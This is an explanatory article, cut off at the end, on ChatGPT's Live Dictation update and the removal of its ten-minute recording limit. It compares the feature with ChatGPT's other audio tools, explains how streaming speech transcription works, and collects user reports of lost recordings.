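# ChatGPT's Live Dictation and the removal of the 10-minute recording limit

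## What changed in November 2026, and when dictation is the right tool

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI announced Live Dictation, a ChatGPT feature that shows a speaker's words as text while they are still talking. The same update removed the ten-minute limit on dictated recordings. ChatGPT already had dictation, which turns a spoken message into text that the user can edit and send.

Before the update, a person tapped the microphone icon, talked for up to ten minutes, stopped, and waited. OpenAI's *Voice Dictation*, a help page that predates the change, describes how the app sends the recording to OpenAI's models, which return a text transcript for editing. This is batch transcription, which begins only after the speaker stops. Live Dictation uses streaming transcription, which turns speech into text piece by piece during the recording. As before, the transcript ends up in the message box, and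 ChatGPT does not answer until the speaker sends it.

Live text is useful even in fairly short messages. Aubard (2026), in *Vous dictez dans ChatGPT ?*, gives the example of a misheard contact's name. A speaker who sees the wrong name appear notices the mistake at once, rather than at the end, when a whole passage may need redoing. The longer recording time probably matters to fewer people. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Now Transcribes as You Talk*, argues that people often ran into the old limit when dictating first drafts, meeting summaries or long prompts. That is fair for those uses, but ten minutes of speech at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute is about 1,500 words, and most requests to a chatbot are much shorter.

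### The rollout and OpenAI's claims for it

The update covers every ChatGPT plan, including the free one, on iOS, Android, the web and the desktop app. *ChatGPT transcribe lo que dice el usuario a medida que habla* (Europa Press, 2026) cites OpenAI's release notes for the change, as does Aubard. *ChatGPT's New Live Dictation Feature Lets You Rant* (Wright, 2026) reports that the rollout began the same day, a Wednesday. The rollout is gradual, so two people on the same plan may have different versions for a while. According to Faisal, OpenAI has given no completion date, and users cannot speed up the update for a particular account.

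The simplest way to find out which version an account has is to dictate a sentence. If words appear before the recording ends, the account has Live Dictation. If none appear, the live text may be hidden, and tapping or clicking the audio waveform will show it. If text still appears only at the end even then, the account has the old version, and it is safest to assume that the ten-minute limit still applies.

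OpenAI describes the new dictation as faster and more reliable than the old. As Faisal points out, the company has published no performance figures, so nobody outside it can measure the claim against the previous version. The speed claim is plausible because much of the text is already on the screen when the speaker stops. "More reliable" could mean that fewer recordings fail or that transcripts contain fewer wrong words, and a recording that goes through can still be full of misheard names. For now, the claim gives users no reason to check transcripts less carefully.

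### Earlier versions of ChatGPT dictation

ChatGPT offered dictation on phones before computers. In *Huge thanks to OpenAI for finally bringing dictation to the browser*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user recalls having to open ChatGPT on both devices just to dictate while working at a computer. They had tried ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature instead, but found it impractical because it interrupted and sent messages too early.

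It is unclear when OpenAI introduced the ten-minute limit. The best clue is another forum thread, *Speech-to-text in ChatGPT app now skips text field*, from May 2025 or earlier, in which one user mentions a five-minute limit and warns that longer recordings may not convert. If that figure was right, OpenAI had already doubled the limit before removing it. But the post describes one person's experience, and the "limit" may have been the point at which long recordings tended to fail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mention no change to recording length between mid-August and the end of October 2026, which suggests that the ten-minute limit was in place by the summer.

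Being able to edit the text before sending it now looks like the whole point of dictation, but some users lost that ability at one stage. In *Voice dictation no longer shows transcribed text before sending (major usability regression)*, a user complains that ChatGPT had begun to send dictated messages before anyone could correct or copy them. The user also reports that when a network fault interrupted a recording, the app offered no way to retry the transcription from the existing audio, so the speaker had to start again. If "more reliable" means that OpenAI has fixed this kind of failure, the fix would help people who dictate at length more than any gain in speed, but OpenAI has not published enough to show whether it has.

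Two better-documented changes came in 2026. On 26 June OpenAI gave dictation a new speech-to-text model on all plans. Tech Dev Notes' *2026-06-26 Release Notes Summary* (2026), from a site that tracks software updates, reports better accuracy on mixed-language, accented, and quiet or whispered speech, and on speech in noisy places. On 14 August OpenAI changed the Android app so that the dictation button stays available after the user has added text or attachments, which lets people combine typing and dictation in the same message.

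Someone who last dictated in the spring and returns in December to find fewer mistakes may be noticing the June model rather than the November update. Neither Wright nor Faisal names the model behind Live Dictation, so it is unclear whether the June improvements carried over unchanged.

### OpenAI's wider work on voice

Wright sees Live Dictation as part of a broader push by OpenAI to make talking to ChatGPT feel more natural than typing one prompt after another, and connects it with the company's need to win a mainstream audience before it goes public. The timing of OpenAI's other releases fits the first part of that reading. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced three audio models for developers in May 2026. One of them, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, is a streaming model, so OpenAI was selling live transcription to other companies about six months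 before it announced the feature for dictation in ChatGPT.

The largest step came in July with GPT-Live, a new generation of models for ChatGPT Voice, the spoken conversation feature in which ChatGPT answers aloud. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that the new models let people interrupt naturally and pause without being cut off. The models also pass questions to OpenAI's latest text models. The article suggests that OpenAI thinks voice will become the main way people use AI.

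By 24 July OpenAI was bringing GPT-Live to its macOS and Windows apps (Rao, 2026, *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop tasks*). On 23 September it opened Voice to plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, and to Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks. A subscriber with access to both can now ask aloud for a spreadsheet or a presentation, end the call, and let the task continue in text. On 15 October OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1, a revised model with more natural accents across languages.

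The number of people who use dictation is unknown. *Introducing GPT‑Live*, OpenAI's July announcement, reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through features such as Voice and Dictation. That figure is a combined total, so dictation could account for most of it or rather little. It is also out of date. According to a 10 November entry in OpenAI's *Versionshinweise* (2026), the German edition of its release notes, use of the voice feature has almost doubled since July. This increase applies to ChatGPT Voice, and the entry doesn't specify whether it refers to people or to time spent talking, so it would be a mistake to double the 150 million.

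According to the same entry, OpenAI is retiring Advanced Voice and Standard Voice, the two previous versions of ChatGPT Voice, on 11 December 2026. Almost everyone who talks to ChatGPT has already moved to GPT-Live. Live video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced Voice until GPT-Live supports them. Older guides that compare dictation with "Advanced Voice Mode" will therefore soon describe a choice that mostly no longer exists.

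### Choosing between dictation and the other audio features

ChatGPT now has at least five features that take in speech or recorded sound. Several of them show a transcript, so they are easy to confuse, especially dictation and Voice. Voice has shown a live transcript inside the ordinary chat since November 2025, according to Engadget's *Now you can use ChatGPT Voice without leaving your chat*, so users can no longer distinguish the two by whether words appear as they speak. The icons help little because both features use a waveform. The waveform icon beside the text field starts a Voice conversation, while the microphone icon starts dictation, which then displays a waveform.

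In a Voice conversation, ChatGPT replies aloud when it takes its turn, and the speaker has no draft to correct first. With dictation, ChatGPT replies only after the speaker has read and sent the text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, the help page for the conversation feature, recommends dictation for turning a single recording into editable text.

The other three features handle longer or existing recordings. Record mode captures a meeting or voice note and writes notes from it. The Meetings plugin, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, also takes meeting notes and saves them in Space, ChatGPT's area for shared pages and files. Audio uploads, which followed on 6 October, let users attach a sound file to a chat and ask for a transcript or summary. The details below come from OpenAI's release notes, its help page *ChatGPT Record*, and, for dictation, reports on the November update.

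| Feature | What it produces | Plans | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | Editable text in the message box | All, including Free | No limit announced since 18 November 2026; ten minutes on accounts without the update |
| ChatGPT Voice | Spoken answers, with the conversation as text in the chat | Free, Go, Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise | Per day: Go and Plus 3 hours; Pro at $100 a month 15 hours; Pro at $200 a month unlimited |
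| Record mode | A transcript with speaker labels, and notes | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu, in the macOS app only | 4 hours (240 minutes) per session |
| Meetings plugin | A summary with action items | Pro and Business, in the macOS app only (beta) | None given in the release notes |
| Audio uploads | A transcript, a summary or answers about the recording | Paid subscriptions and workspaces | None given in the release notes |

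The Voice limits date from 9 September. Go and Plus both include three hours, but Go uses a smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini. OpenAI's September list gives no figure for Free accounts or workplace plans. Voice is also available on fewer plans on the desktop than in general. When it launched there in July, Rao listed Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise, but not Free or Go.

Older reports list a 120-minute limit for Record mode, but the current help page lists 240 minutes. That page also mentions Meetings and automatically joining calls from a calendar, so it appears to be recent. The higher figure is the one to plan by, though OpenAI warns that all limits may change. Recording stops automatically at four hours, and ChatGPT writes notes from what it has.

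The table lists no time limit for Meetings or audio uploads, but one may still exist, so a person with a six-hour recording would do well to test it first. Access to uploads can also vary by region, app version, model and workspace settings. OpenAI has promised Meetings to Enterprise customers "soon". Faisal reports that OpenAI launched Space for Plus subscribers on 20 November but doesn't mention the Meetings plugin being extended to them, so Plus subscribers with Space may still lack the tool that adds meeting notes to it.

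Free accounts can use only two of the five features, Dictation and Voice. Of those, only Dictation produces text that the speaker can correct before ChatGPT acts on it. Removing the ten-minute limit therefore makes the biggest difference on the free plan, whereas Plus subscribers with a Mac could already record for hours.

### A long message, an interview and an existing file

Suppose a tenant wants to explain a dispute with a landlord and have ChatGPT turn the story into a letter. The full account, with dates and earlier phone calls, takes a quarter of an hour. Under the old version, the tenant would have had to stop at ten minutes and start a second recording. Now one recording can hold it all, on any plan and any device that has the update. Dictation works best for one person who has a lot to say and wants to look over the words before ChatGPT works on them. OpenAI's demonstration video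 shows a similar use, preparing a best man's speech.

Voice would suit the tenant better earlier on, when the facts are still unclear and questions from ChatGPT might help sort them out. OpenAI's training site, the Academy, makes a similar distinction. Its examples for the voice features include brainstorming on the go and practising a presentation aloud, while it recommends dictation for capturing spoken ideas immediately without losing detail. The tenant could also use both, talking the problem through first and then dictating the full account. Record mode could capture the story too, but it requires a Mac and a paid plan, and it would add notes that someone who wants a letter doesn't need.

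Record mode suits a two-person interview better than dictation. Dictation treats whatever the microphone picks up as one message from one user, and none of the reports on the November update describes a way to mark who said what. This is a serious problem for a question-and-answer text, and live text does not solve it. Record mode can distinguish several speakers. When it cannot identify someone by name, it uses a label such as "Speaker 1", which the user can replace afterwards. A session can last up to four hours, which is enough for nearly any interview, and the user can pause and resume it.

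Record mode also works for remote interviews. When Plus subscribers received the feature, *ChatGPT adds audio transcription feature for desktop users* explained that it captures the computer's sound as well as the microphone, so it can pick up both sides of a call. The summaries include timestamps, which make passages easier to find. If the interview is on the user's calendar, ChatGPT can join automatically only when the event has a Google Meet link; for Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Webex, the user has to start the recording manually. OpenAI cautions that Record mode works best in English. Record mode is off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, so employees may not see the button until the workspace owner turns it on.

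The Meetings plugin is the weaker choice for an interview, even for the Pro and Business users who have it. OpenAI describes its output as personalised summaries with action items, which suit a project team after a call, but a journalist or researcher wants the exact words. Both Record mode and Meetings delete the audio after processing it, so an interviewer can't use it to check a doubtful quotation. An interviewer who intends to quote should also use a separate recorder, with the other person's consent.

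That separate recording also solves the problem for people without a Mac, who can record the interview on a phone and upload the file to ChatGPT afterwards if they have a paid plan. OpenAI's announcement of audio uploads lists interviews, meetings and lectures as suitable material but doesn't mention speaker labels, so it is sensible to test a few minutes of a two-voice recording before relying on the result. Someone on the free plan can dictate instead and say each speaker's name aloud at every change, but this is clumsy and will probably only work for a short exchange.

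Dictation is the wrong starting point for a recording that already exists, because it transcribes what reaches the microphone, and the reports on the November update mention no way to give it a file. With audio uploads, a user can attach a 50-minute lecture to a conversation and ask for a full transcript, structured notes or the answer to one question about what the lecturer said. OpenAI warns that the transcripts may contain errors and that performance may vary across languages.

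Now that recordings no longer stop at ten minutes, a Free user could transcribe the lecture by playing it through a loudspeaker during dictation. This would take the full 50 minutes, and the microphone would pick up background noise as well as the lecturer. It might work for a short voice message, but for a lecture, a month of a paid plan or a separate transcription program would probably produce a better transcript with less effort.

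## How to dictate, and how the text appears while you speak

Dictating a message takes only a few taps or clicks, and the steps are much the same on a phone and a computer.

1. Open a chat and select the microphone icon in the message box. On the web its label is "Dictate".
2. Allow the app or browser to use the microphone, if it asks.
3. Start talking. A waveform moves while ChatGPT records.
4. Tap or click the waveform to show the live text, and again to hide it.
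5. Stop the recording. The transcript appears in the message box.
6. Read the transcript and correct it by typing.
7. Send it like any other message.

On the web, the "Start Voice" button is to the right of the microphone, so anyone who hears ChatGPT answer aloud has probably pressed "Start Voice" by mistake. The microphone permission step comes from OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT Voice. Both features need the microphone, so someone who has already used Voice in the same app or browser may not see the permission request again.

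Reports differ on whether the live text is visible from the start. Faisal describes a transcript that builds up on the screen as soon as the user talks, while *ChatGPT新增“实时听写”功能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, tells users to click the waveform to see it. People who lose their thread when they watch their words appear may prefer to keep the text hidden until they have finished.

According to both reports, users edit the text after they stop recording. A speaker who notices a wrong name halfway through can stop to fix it or wait until the end. They could also say "no, Marcus with a C," but those words will probably end up in the transcript too. ChatGPT would most likely understand the correction, but it would look odd in a text meant for someone else.

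An account without the update shows no text until the recording ends. *ChatGPT libera ditado ao vivo sem limite de 10 minutos* (Batista, 2026) adds that Live Dictation may work on some of a person's devices before others, so it makes sense to install any available app update and then test each device. Words that appear gradually after the recording ends are not a sign of Live Dictation, because software can also display a finished transcript bit by bit.

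### From sound to words

A microphone converts changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second, storing each measurement, or sample, as a number. OpenAI's example code for developers uses 24,000 samples a second. Words are hard to recognise from raw samples because the same word produces different numbers each time someone says it. Speech recognition systems therefore usually start by measuring how much energy the sound has at low, middle and high frequencies over a very short time. Whoever is speaking, an "s" has most of its energy at high frequencies and an "oo" at low ones.

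OpenAI has not published how its current speech models work internally, but *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), a technical report on a streaming model from the French company Mistral, describes the whole process for that model. Mistral's software takes in 16,000 audio samples a second. Every 10 milliseconds it calculates the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands, so a second of speech becomes 100 columns of 128 numbers. The result, called a log-Mel spectrogram, is like a picture of the sound, with time along one side and frequency along the other.

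A neural network then turns the picture into words. This program learned from a very large number of recordings by adjusting its internal numbers until its output matched their known transcripts. In Mistral's model, the first part of the network condenses the columns into one summary for every 80 milliseconds of sound. The second part, a language model, combines each new summary with the text so far and outputs either a piece of a word or, if it is too early to write anything, a blank.

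Mistral built this second part from an existing text model, which had already learned which words tend to follow others. After "I met Marcus in", a year or a place is much more likely than a verb, and these patterns help when the sound is muffled. They can also lead the system to choose a word that fits the sentence but nobody said. Mistral encountered a version of this problem during training, when the model began to rely more and more on the text and ignore the audio, and had to add a mathematical penalty to restore the balance.

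### Batch and streaming transcription

A batch transcription system has the whole recording before it writes anything, so it can use later words to interpret earlier ones. For example, the word after "nineteen" can show whether it is part of a year, as in "nineteen ninety-eight", or a count, as in "nineteen people". A streaming system must either show a word before it receives the ones that follow or delay showing it.

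One way to produce live text is to run a batch model repeatedly on the sound recorded so far. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a common choice. However, batch models are trained with the sound both before and after each word, so they perform worse when the later sound is missing. *Voxtral Realtime* notes that the problem grows as the delay shrinks. The other way is to train a model for live speech from the beginning, using only past sound and a short, fixed delay, as Mistral did.

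Batch transcription instead makes the speaker wait at the end. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports that GPT-Transcribe, OpenAI's current batch model for developers, works about 34 times faster than real time. At that speed, a ten-minute recording would take about 18 seconds, not counting the upload. Streaming transcription does nearly all of that work before the speaker stops.

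### Provisional text, final text and pauses

A streaming system normally sends provisional text while the person is speaking, then sends the final text for each stretch of speech when that stretch ends. It may change the provisional text until then.

*Decode Early, Verify Late* (Kim, 2026) measured how closely provisional text can match the final text, using Qwen3-ASR, a leading open speech recognition model, on short English recordings. In the median case, the last provisional text matched the first 88% of the words in the final text on one set of recordings and the first 82% on another. The share of wrong words on the screen may be lower than the remaining 12% or 18%, because the last provisional version can miss words spoken just before the speaker stopped, and a single early difference ends the match even if everything after it is the same. Still, the results show why the end of a live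 transcript is the least reliable part.

Dictation also requires a way to detect where a stretch of speech ends. Many voice applications wait for a set period of silence, and Kim tested waits of 0.3 and 0.6 seconds. With a shorter wait, the application produces final text sooner but is more likely to mistake a hesitation for the end of a sentence. In ChatGPT dictation the user ends the recording, so a pause for thought does not send the message. The app could still finalise the text at each pause in the background. If it does, a long hesitation in the middle of a sentence may cause it to finalise the earlier words without the later ones that would have helped it transcribe them.

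Silence can cause transcription errors. *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System* (Macháček, Dabre and Bojar, 2023) tested a filter that removes silence before Whisper processes the sound. On German speech from interpreters, who pause often, the filter cut the word error rate (roughly, the share of words that come out wrong) from 12.8% to 9.7% at the shortest setting. On fluent English speeches, it barely changed the error rate and added up to 0.4 seconds of delay. Newer designs may not need the filter. Mistral's model, for example, has learned to output blanks during silence without a separate pause detector.

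### A worked example: two guesses that agree

The same 2023 paper introduced Whisper-Streaming, a program that makes Whisper produce live text. It is no longer a leading system, but its main rule, LocalAgreement, is simple enough to follow by hand. Each time new sound arrives, the program transcribes the current passage again from the beginning, compares the result with the previous one, and confirms only the opening words that are the same in both.

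Suppose someone says "I met Marcus in 1998 at college", and the program makes four guesses as the sentence unfolds.

| Guess | Text of the guess | Confirmed so far | Not yet confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I met Marcus in nine | Nothing | I met Marcus in nine |
| 2 | I met Marcus in nineteen | I met Marcus in | nineteen |
| 3 | I met Marcus in 1998 at | I met Marcus in | 1998 at |
| 4 | I met Marcus in 1998 at college | I met Marcus in 1998 at | college |

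The first guess can't confirm any words because there is no earlier guess to compare it with. It ends in "nine" because the speaker is only halfway through saying "nineteen". The second guess matches the first on four words, so those are confirmed. The comparison uses whole words, so "nine" doesn't match "nineteen" and the number isn't confirmed yet.

The third guess adds no confirmed words. The audio now includes "ninety-eight", so the program has rewritten the number as a year, which no longer matches "nineteen". The program doesn't confirm "1998 at" until the fourth guess repeats it. "College" has appeared only once, so the program will confirm it after another matching guess or when the recording ends.

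Whisper-Streaming holds back unconfirmed words. A dictation app could instead show them immediately and replace them when the transcription changes, so the user would see "nine" become "nineteen" and then "1998". The text would appear sooner, but the changes would make it more distracting to read.

Agreement shows that a guess is stable, but a stable guess can still be wrong. If the first two guesses had both contained "Marcos", the rule would have confirmed the wrong name. The mistake would probably have remained, because Whisper-Streaming ignores later changes to confirmed words. Macháček and colleagues explain that such changes rarely affect the meaning. That may be true of the parliamentary speeches they used to test the program, but a changed letter in a name or digit in a date can matter a great deal in a dictated message.

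They required two matching guesses because another team's earlier comparison had found that number the most effective. But *WhisperPipe* (2026), which proposes another way of adapting Whisper to live speech, argues that a fixed requirement may not balance speed and stability best in every acoustic setting. A clear voice in a quiet room might need less checking than a phone call from a station platform.

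### How long a word takes to appear

The delay under this rule depends on how often the program makes a guess and how long each guess takes. Suppose it collects sound in 0.5-second chunks, and sending a chunk, processing it and returning the text takes another 0.3 seconds.

The speaker finishes the word "Marcus" just after one chunk has closed. The word has to wait almost 0.5 seconds for the next chunk to close, and the text then takes 0.3 seconds to come back. "Marcus" therefore appears as provisional text about 0.8 seconds after the speaker said it. The second guess has to wait for one more chunk, which adds 0.5 seconds:

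0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3 seconds until the program confirms the word.

If the speaker finishes the word just before a chunk closes, the first wait disappears, so the word appears after 0.3 seconds and the program confirms it after 0.8. Processing time counts only once in either sum because the program finishes the first guess while collecting the next chunk. Each further guess a word needs, as "1998" did, adds another half-second.

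These figures assume a fast computer. In tests on English speeches with half-second chunks, Macháček and colleagues found an average delay of 1.02 seconds excluding computing time and 3.27 seconds including it. The delays differ because a guess that takes longer than a chunk holds up the next one. *WhisperFlow* (2024), a study of how to run such models faster, divides the delay into the wait for the next round of processing plus at least two full rounds. If each round took one second instead of 0.3, "Marcus" would take two to three seconds. Crowded servers could therefore slow live text even when the user's connection is good.

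Longer chunks of audio give the model more context. With half-second chunks, Whisper-Streaming had a word error rate of 8.5% on the English speeches. With two-second chunks, the rate fell to 8.0%, close to the 7.9% that Whisper achieved with the complete recordings. But the average delay rose to 5.45 seconds, which few people would want when dictating.

### Delay and accuracy in newer models

Newer models get close to batch accuracy with much shorter waits. Mistral trained its model to work at many delays, so its results make it unusually easy to see how waiting affects accuracy. The table gives word error rates from *Voxtral Realtime*, with Mistral's batch model for comparison. The last column is an average over 13 languages.

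| Delay | Short English recordings | Long English recordings | 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 seconds | 9.95% | 9.29% | 10.80% |
| 0.48 seconds | 8.47% | 7.73% | 8.72% |
| 0.96 seconds | 7.94% | 7.13% | 7.70% |
| 2.4 seconds | 7.72% | 6.93% | 6.73% |
| Batch model | 7.27% | 7.11% | 5.90% |

In English, most of the accuracy gain comes from the first small increases in delay. On short recordings, increasing the delay from about a quarter of a second to half a second removes roughly 1.5 errors per hundred words, while increasing it from one second to 2.4 removes only about 0.2. The multilingual average keeps improving at longer delays. On long English recordings, the slowest live setting was more accurate than the batch model.

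The same comparison includes weaker systems. DSM, a streaming method from 2025, had an error rate of 12.26% on short English recordings with a delay of half a second. A larger version lowered the error rate to 8.11% but increased the delay to 2.5 seconds. NVIDIA's Nemotron Streaming had an error rate of 9.59% on short recordings with a delay of 0.56 seconds, but 14.29% on long ones. A good result on short clips therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will transcribe fifteen minutes of speech.

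Kim's tests from November 2026 show that live transcription still adds far more errors with some models than with others. Qwen3-ASR's error rate rose only slightly between batch use and the model's official streaming mode, from 1.78% to 1.94% on requests to voice assistants and from 4.75% to 5.14% on more difficult recordings. On the same two sets, NVIDIA's error rates rose from 1.74% to 5.62% and from 4.68% to 11.51%. That comparison is rather unfair to streaming, because NVIDIA offers a separate and far smaller model for live speech. These percentages can't be compared with Mistral's, because the recordings were different.

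However, according to Kim, the three most accurate openly available models on a widely used public ranking were still all batch models on 10 November 2026, and the best streaming model ranked 38th out of 64.

Kim's own method is meant to avoid the choice. The server shows provisional text during speech and keeps the latest version as a draft. When the speaker stops, the model checks the draft against the complete audio in one pass, keeps everything up to the first mistake and redoes the rest. With Qwen3-ASR, this gave error rates of 1.77% and 4.65%, practically the same as batch transcription. The final text was ready about 25 milliseconds after speech ended, a delay too short to notice.

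The results call for caution, partly because Kim works at Nari Labs, which sells a transcription service based on the method. All the recordings were single sentences or short turns in English, and an AI model wrote the reference transcripts for one of the two sets. Checking a long dictated message may be harder. But the basic idea is sound, so an app can show imperfect live text and still deliver a final transcript of batch quality.

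### OpenAI's transcription models

OpenAI has not said which model or method Live Dictation uses. The best available clue is what the company has published about the speech models it sells to developers.

OpenAI has two current transcription models. *Transcription*, its overview for developers, recommends GPT-Transcribe for finished recordings and GPT-Live-Transcribe for microphones, calls and other live sound. GPT-Live-Transcribe produces only text and is separate from GPT-Live, the family of models behind ChatGPT Voice. It succeeds GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the streaming model from May 2026, which developers can still use but OpenAI no longer recommends for new projects.

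GPT-Live-Transcribe is the obvious candidate for the model behind Live Dictation, since it does the same job and OpenAI had released it by the end of July. This is an inference, and OpenAI could equally be using an internal version, an older model or a combination of two.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, compares the new live model with its predecessor. Across 22 languages in Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the error rate fell slightly, from 20.33% to 19.70%. On real-world recordings in nine languages, it fell from 11.65% to 9.60%, a useful reduction of about one error in six. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests and are averages across languages, so it is hard to tell from them how well the model handles English or any other single language.

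The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured a word error rate of 3.31% for GPT-Transcribe, OpenAI's batch model, which is 0.7 percentage points lower than the previous OpenAI model. That is a good result, but ElevenLabs (2.3%), Google (2.9%) and Mistral (3%) did better. The figure doesn't cover OpenAI's live model, so it doesn't show how that model compares.

OpenAI's *Realtime transcription*, the current guide for developers, describes the same two stages. GPT-Live-Transcribe sends pieces of provisional text as speech arrives, then the final text once the application signals that a stretch of speech has ended. The model does not detect pauses for this purpose, so the application has to. OpenAI also tells developers to decide how their app will revise text on screen when later pieces correct earlier ones.

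Developers can choose among five delay settings, from "minimal" to "xhigh". OpenAI suggests "low" for live captions and "high" when accuracy matters more than speed. It gives no fixed delay in milliseconds for any setting and advises developers to measure the delay with their own recordings. A fairly high setting would make sense for dictation, because nobody has to act on the words until the speaker has finished. If ChatGPT uses this model, OpenAI has not said at which setting.

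The model also doesn't return confidence scores, which some systems provide to estimate how likely each word is to be correct. An app that relied on the model alone would have no direct way to highlight doubtful words, so a misheard name would look the same as a correct one.

Developers can help both models by giving them a short description of the recording, a list of names or technical terms, and the languages to expect. In OpenAI's test of how well GPT-Live-Transcribe captured the meaning of speech, adding a description raised the score from 38.5% to 44.6%. Earlier messages in a chat could serve the same purpose in ChatGPT, but OpenAI has not said whether dictation uses them. The published steps for Live Dictation include no place to enter a list of names.

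ChatGPT might also use one model for the live text and another for the final version. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) recommends GPT-Transcribe for developers who want higher accuracy after a stretch of live speech ends. An app could show the live model's words during the recording and replace them with a more accurate transcript at the end, much as Kim's method does with a single model.

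To look for signs that ChatGPT revises the transcript after the recording, users can dictate a few sentences with an unusual name and a date, then compare the live text just before they stop with the text in the message box. A change in an earlier sentence would suggest a revision, but the absence of one would prove little, because the live text may already have been right. Either way, ChatGPT will receive the version in the message box, so that is the version to correct.

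## How to dictate for longer than ten minutes

Recordings can now run longer than ten minutes, but Batista points out that OpenAI has not ruled out other technical or usage limits.

None of the reports on the update mentions a new maximum recording length. OpenAI's dictation help page doesn't list a limit either, but it was written before the update, when there probably was one, so the omission is weak evidence that there is no limit now.

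It is too early to tell how well 20- or 30-minute recordings work. Batista and Aubard describe the announcement rather than a long test of their own, and user reports from after 18 November are hard to find. Anyone planning a long recording has to rely on simple arithmetic and on what went wrong with the earlier version.

### The size of a 25-minute recording

Suppose the organiser of a village fair is stepping down and wants ChatGPT to turn what she knows into a guide for her successor. She talks for 25 minutes at about 140 words a minute, a little below the ordinary speaking pace because she stops to think. That comes to about 3,500 words.

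Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English, her 3,500-word account is about 4,700 tokens.

The size of the audio depends on compression. Uncompressed single-channel sound, at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, takes up 32,000 bytes a second, so a 25-minute (1,500-second) recording takes up 48 MB. Speech compressed to 24 kilobits a second takes up only 3,000 bytes a second, or 4.5 MB for the same recording.

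| | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,400 | 3,500 |
| Tokens | About 1,900 | About 4,700 |
| Uncompressed audio | 19.2 MB | 48 MB |
| Audio at 24 kilobits a second | 1.8 MB | 4.5 MB |

The organiser's account is unlikely to be too long for the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including earlier messages and its own answer. Even a window of 16,000 tokens, small for a current model, would hold the account and leave about 11,300 tokens free. A long existing chat could use up that space, so it would be better for her to start a new one.

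The message box may have its own length limit. She can test this by pasting in 3,500 words of any text and seeing whether the app accepts them.

The four-hour limit that OpenAI sets for Record mode doesn't apply to dictation, and neither do the daily limits for ChatGPT Voice.

People who search online for a file limit will often find 25 MiB (about 26 MB). Nguyen, writing for the transcription company Sonix, explains that this limit applies to an older Whisper service for developers, not to every audio feature in ChatGPT. The organiser's recording would exceed the limit if it were uncompressed, but at 24 kilobits a second she could talk for more than two hours before reaching it.

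### Pauses and interruptions

A long silence might also end a recording. *ChatGPT Business* (2026), OpenAI's release notes for that plan, describes a check added to its phone apps in August. If a Voice conversation in the background seems inactive, ChatGPT asks whether the user is still there and ends the session if nobody responds. The notes describe no such check for dictation, but OpenAI has a good reason to switch off a forgotten microphone now that people can record indefinitely. If the organiser needs several minutes to find an old invoice, it is safer for her to stop the recording first.

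She should also keep ChatGPT on the screen. In *In-App Microphone Auto-Submit Breaks Workflow*, a forum thread from July 2025 or earlier, an iPhone user complains that ChatGPT sent the unfinished message after a phone call, an alarm or a switch to another app. An Android user in *Transcription Failures with Voice Messages on ChatGPT* lost many recordings because rotating the phone reset them to zero. OpenAI may have fixed both problems since, but neither the reports on the update nor the help page states that dictation continues in the background.

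### Why a service might limit recordings

OpenAI has not explained why it limited recordings to ten minutes or why it has dropped the limit. The reasons below are general ones that would apply to any dictation service.

Batch transcription sends a long recording as one large upload. On a weak mobile connection that uploads one megabit a second, the organiser's 25-minute recording would take 36 seconds to upload compressed and more than six minutes uncompressed. Servers often drop requests that take too long, so long recordings are more likely to fail. Transcription would then take another 44 seconds at about 34 times real time, the speed quoted earlier for OpenAI's batch model.

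Every minute of audio also uses the service's computing time, even when someone has left the microphone on by accident. And if the whole recording is sent in a single upload, one failure can lose all of it. A time limit caps how much work a person can lose at a time.

There is no evidence that ChatGPT sent uncompressed audio or used that developer service for dictation, so the 25 MiB figure may not explain the ten-minute limit, even though ten minutes of uncompressed audio fits within 25 MiB and 15 minutes does not.

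Streaming transcription avoids the large upload at the end, which may be why OpenAI could remove the limit. But the connection now matters throughout the recording. Under the old system, a weak signal in the eighth minute might have done no harm if it recovered before the upload.

Some competitors still have limits. Wispr raised the maximum in its dictation app, Flow, from 6 to 20 minutes in April 2026, according to its *Longer dictation sessions* (2026). Flow warns users at 19 minutes, which gives them time to finish a thought. If ChatGPT still has an unpublished limit, users can't count on a similar warning.

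### Recordings lost before the update

Many users of the old version had trouble long before ten minutes. In *Transcription Failures with Voice Messages on ChatGPT*, one user wrote in February 2025 that explanations of more than three minutes tended to end in a network error, and that the retry button never worked. Another user occasionally recovered a recording with the button, but only when it was fairly short, and suspected that the server was timing out.

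*Error in transcribing my voice memo's causing me to lose minutes*, a thread from May 2025 or earlier, suggests that transcription failures were worse on some devices. An Android user found that they became more frequent once a recording reached three minutes. The user's friend had recorded more than ten hours in total on an iPhone without losing anything, although the iPhone app stopped each recording at ten minutes. But someone else in the thread had the same trouble on the website, so Android can't be the whole explanation.

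Based on the same thread, the ten-minute limit seems to have existed on iPhones by May 2025. That makes it less likely that the five-minute limit another user mentioned around that time applied to everyone. A third user lost a 14-minute recording, so the app may not have enforced either limit consistently.

Other users describe similar losses:

- In *Requesting better handling of long messages in voice and dictation*, one person lost more than eight minutes of speech and another lost ten. Carlos_leite reported the same problem there on 8 June 2025, as did Franco_Hoisl on 18 July.
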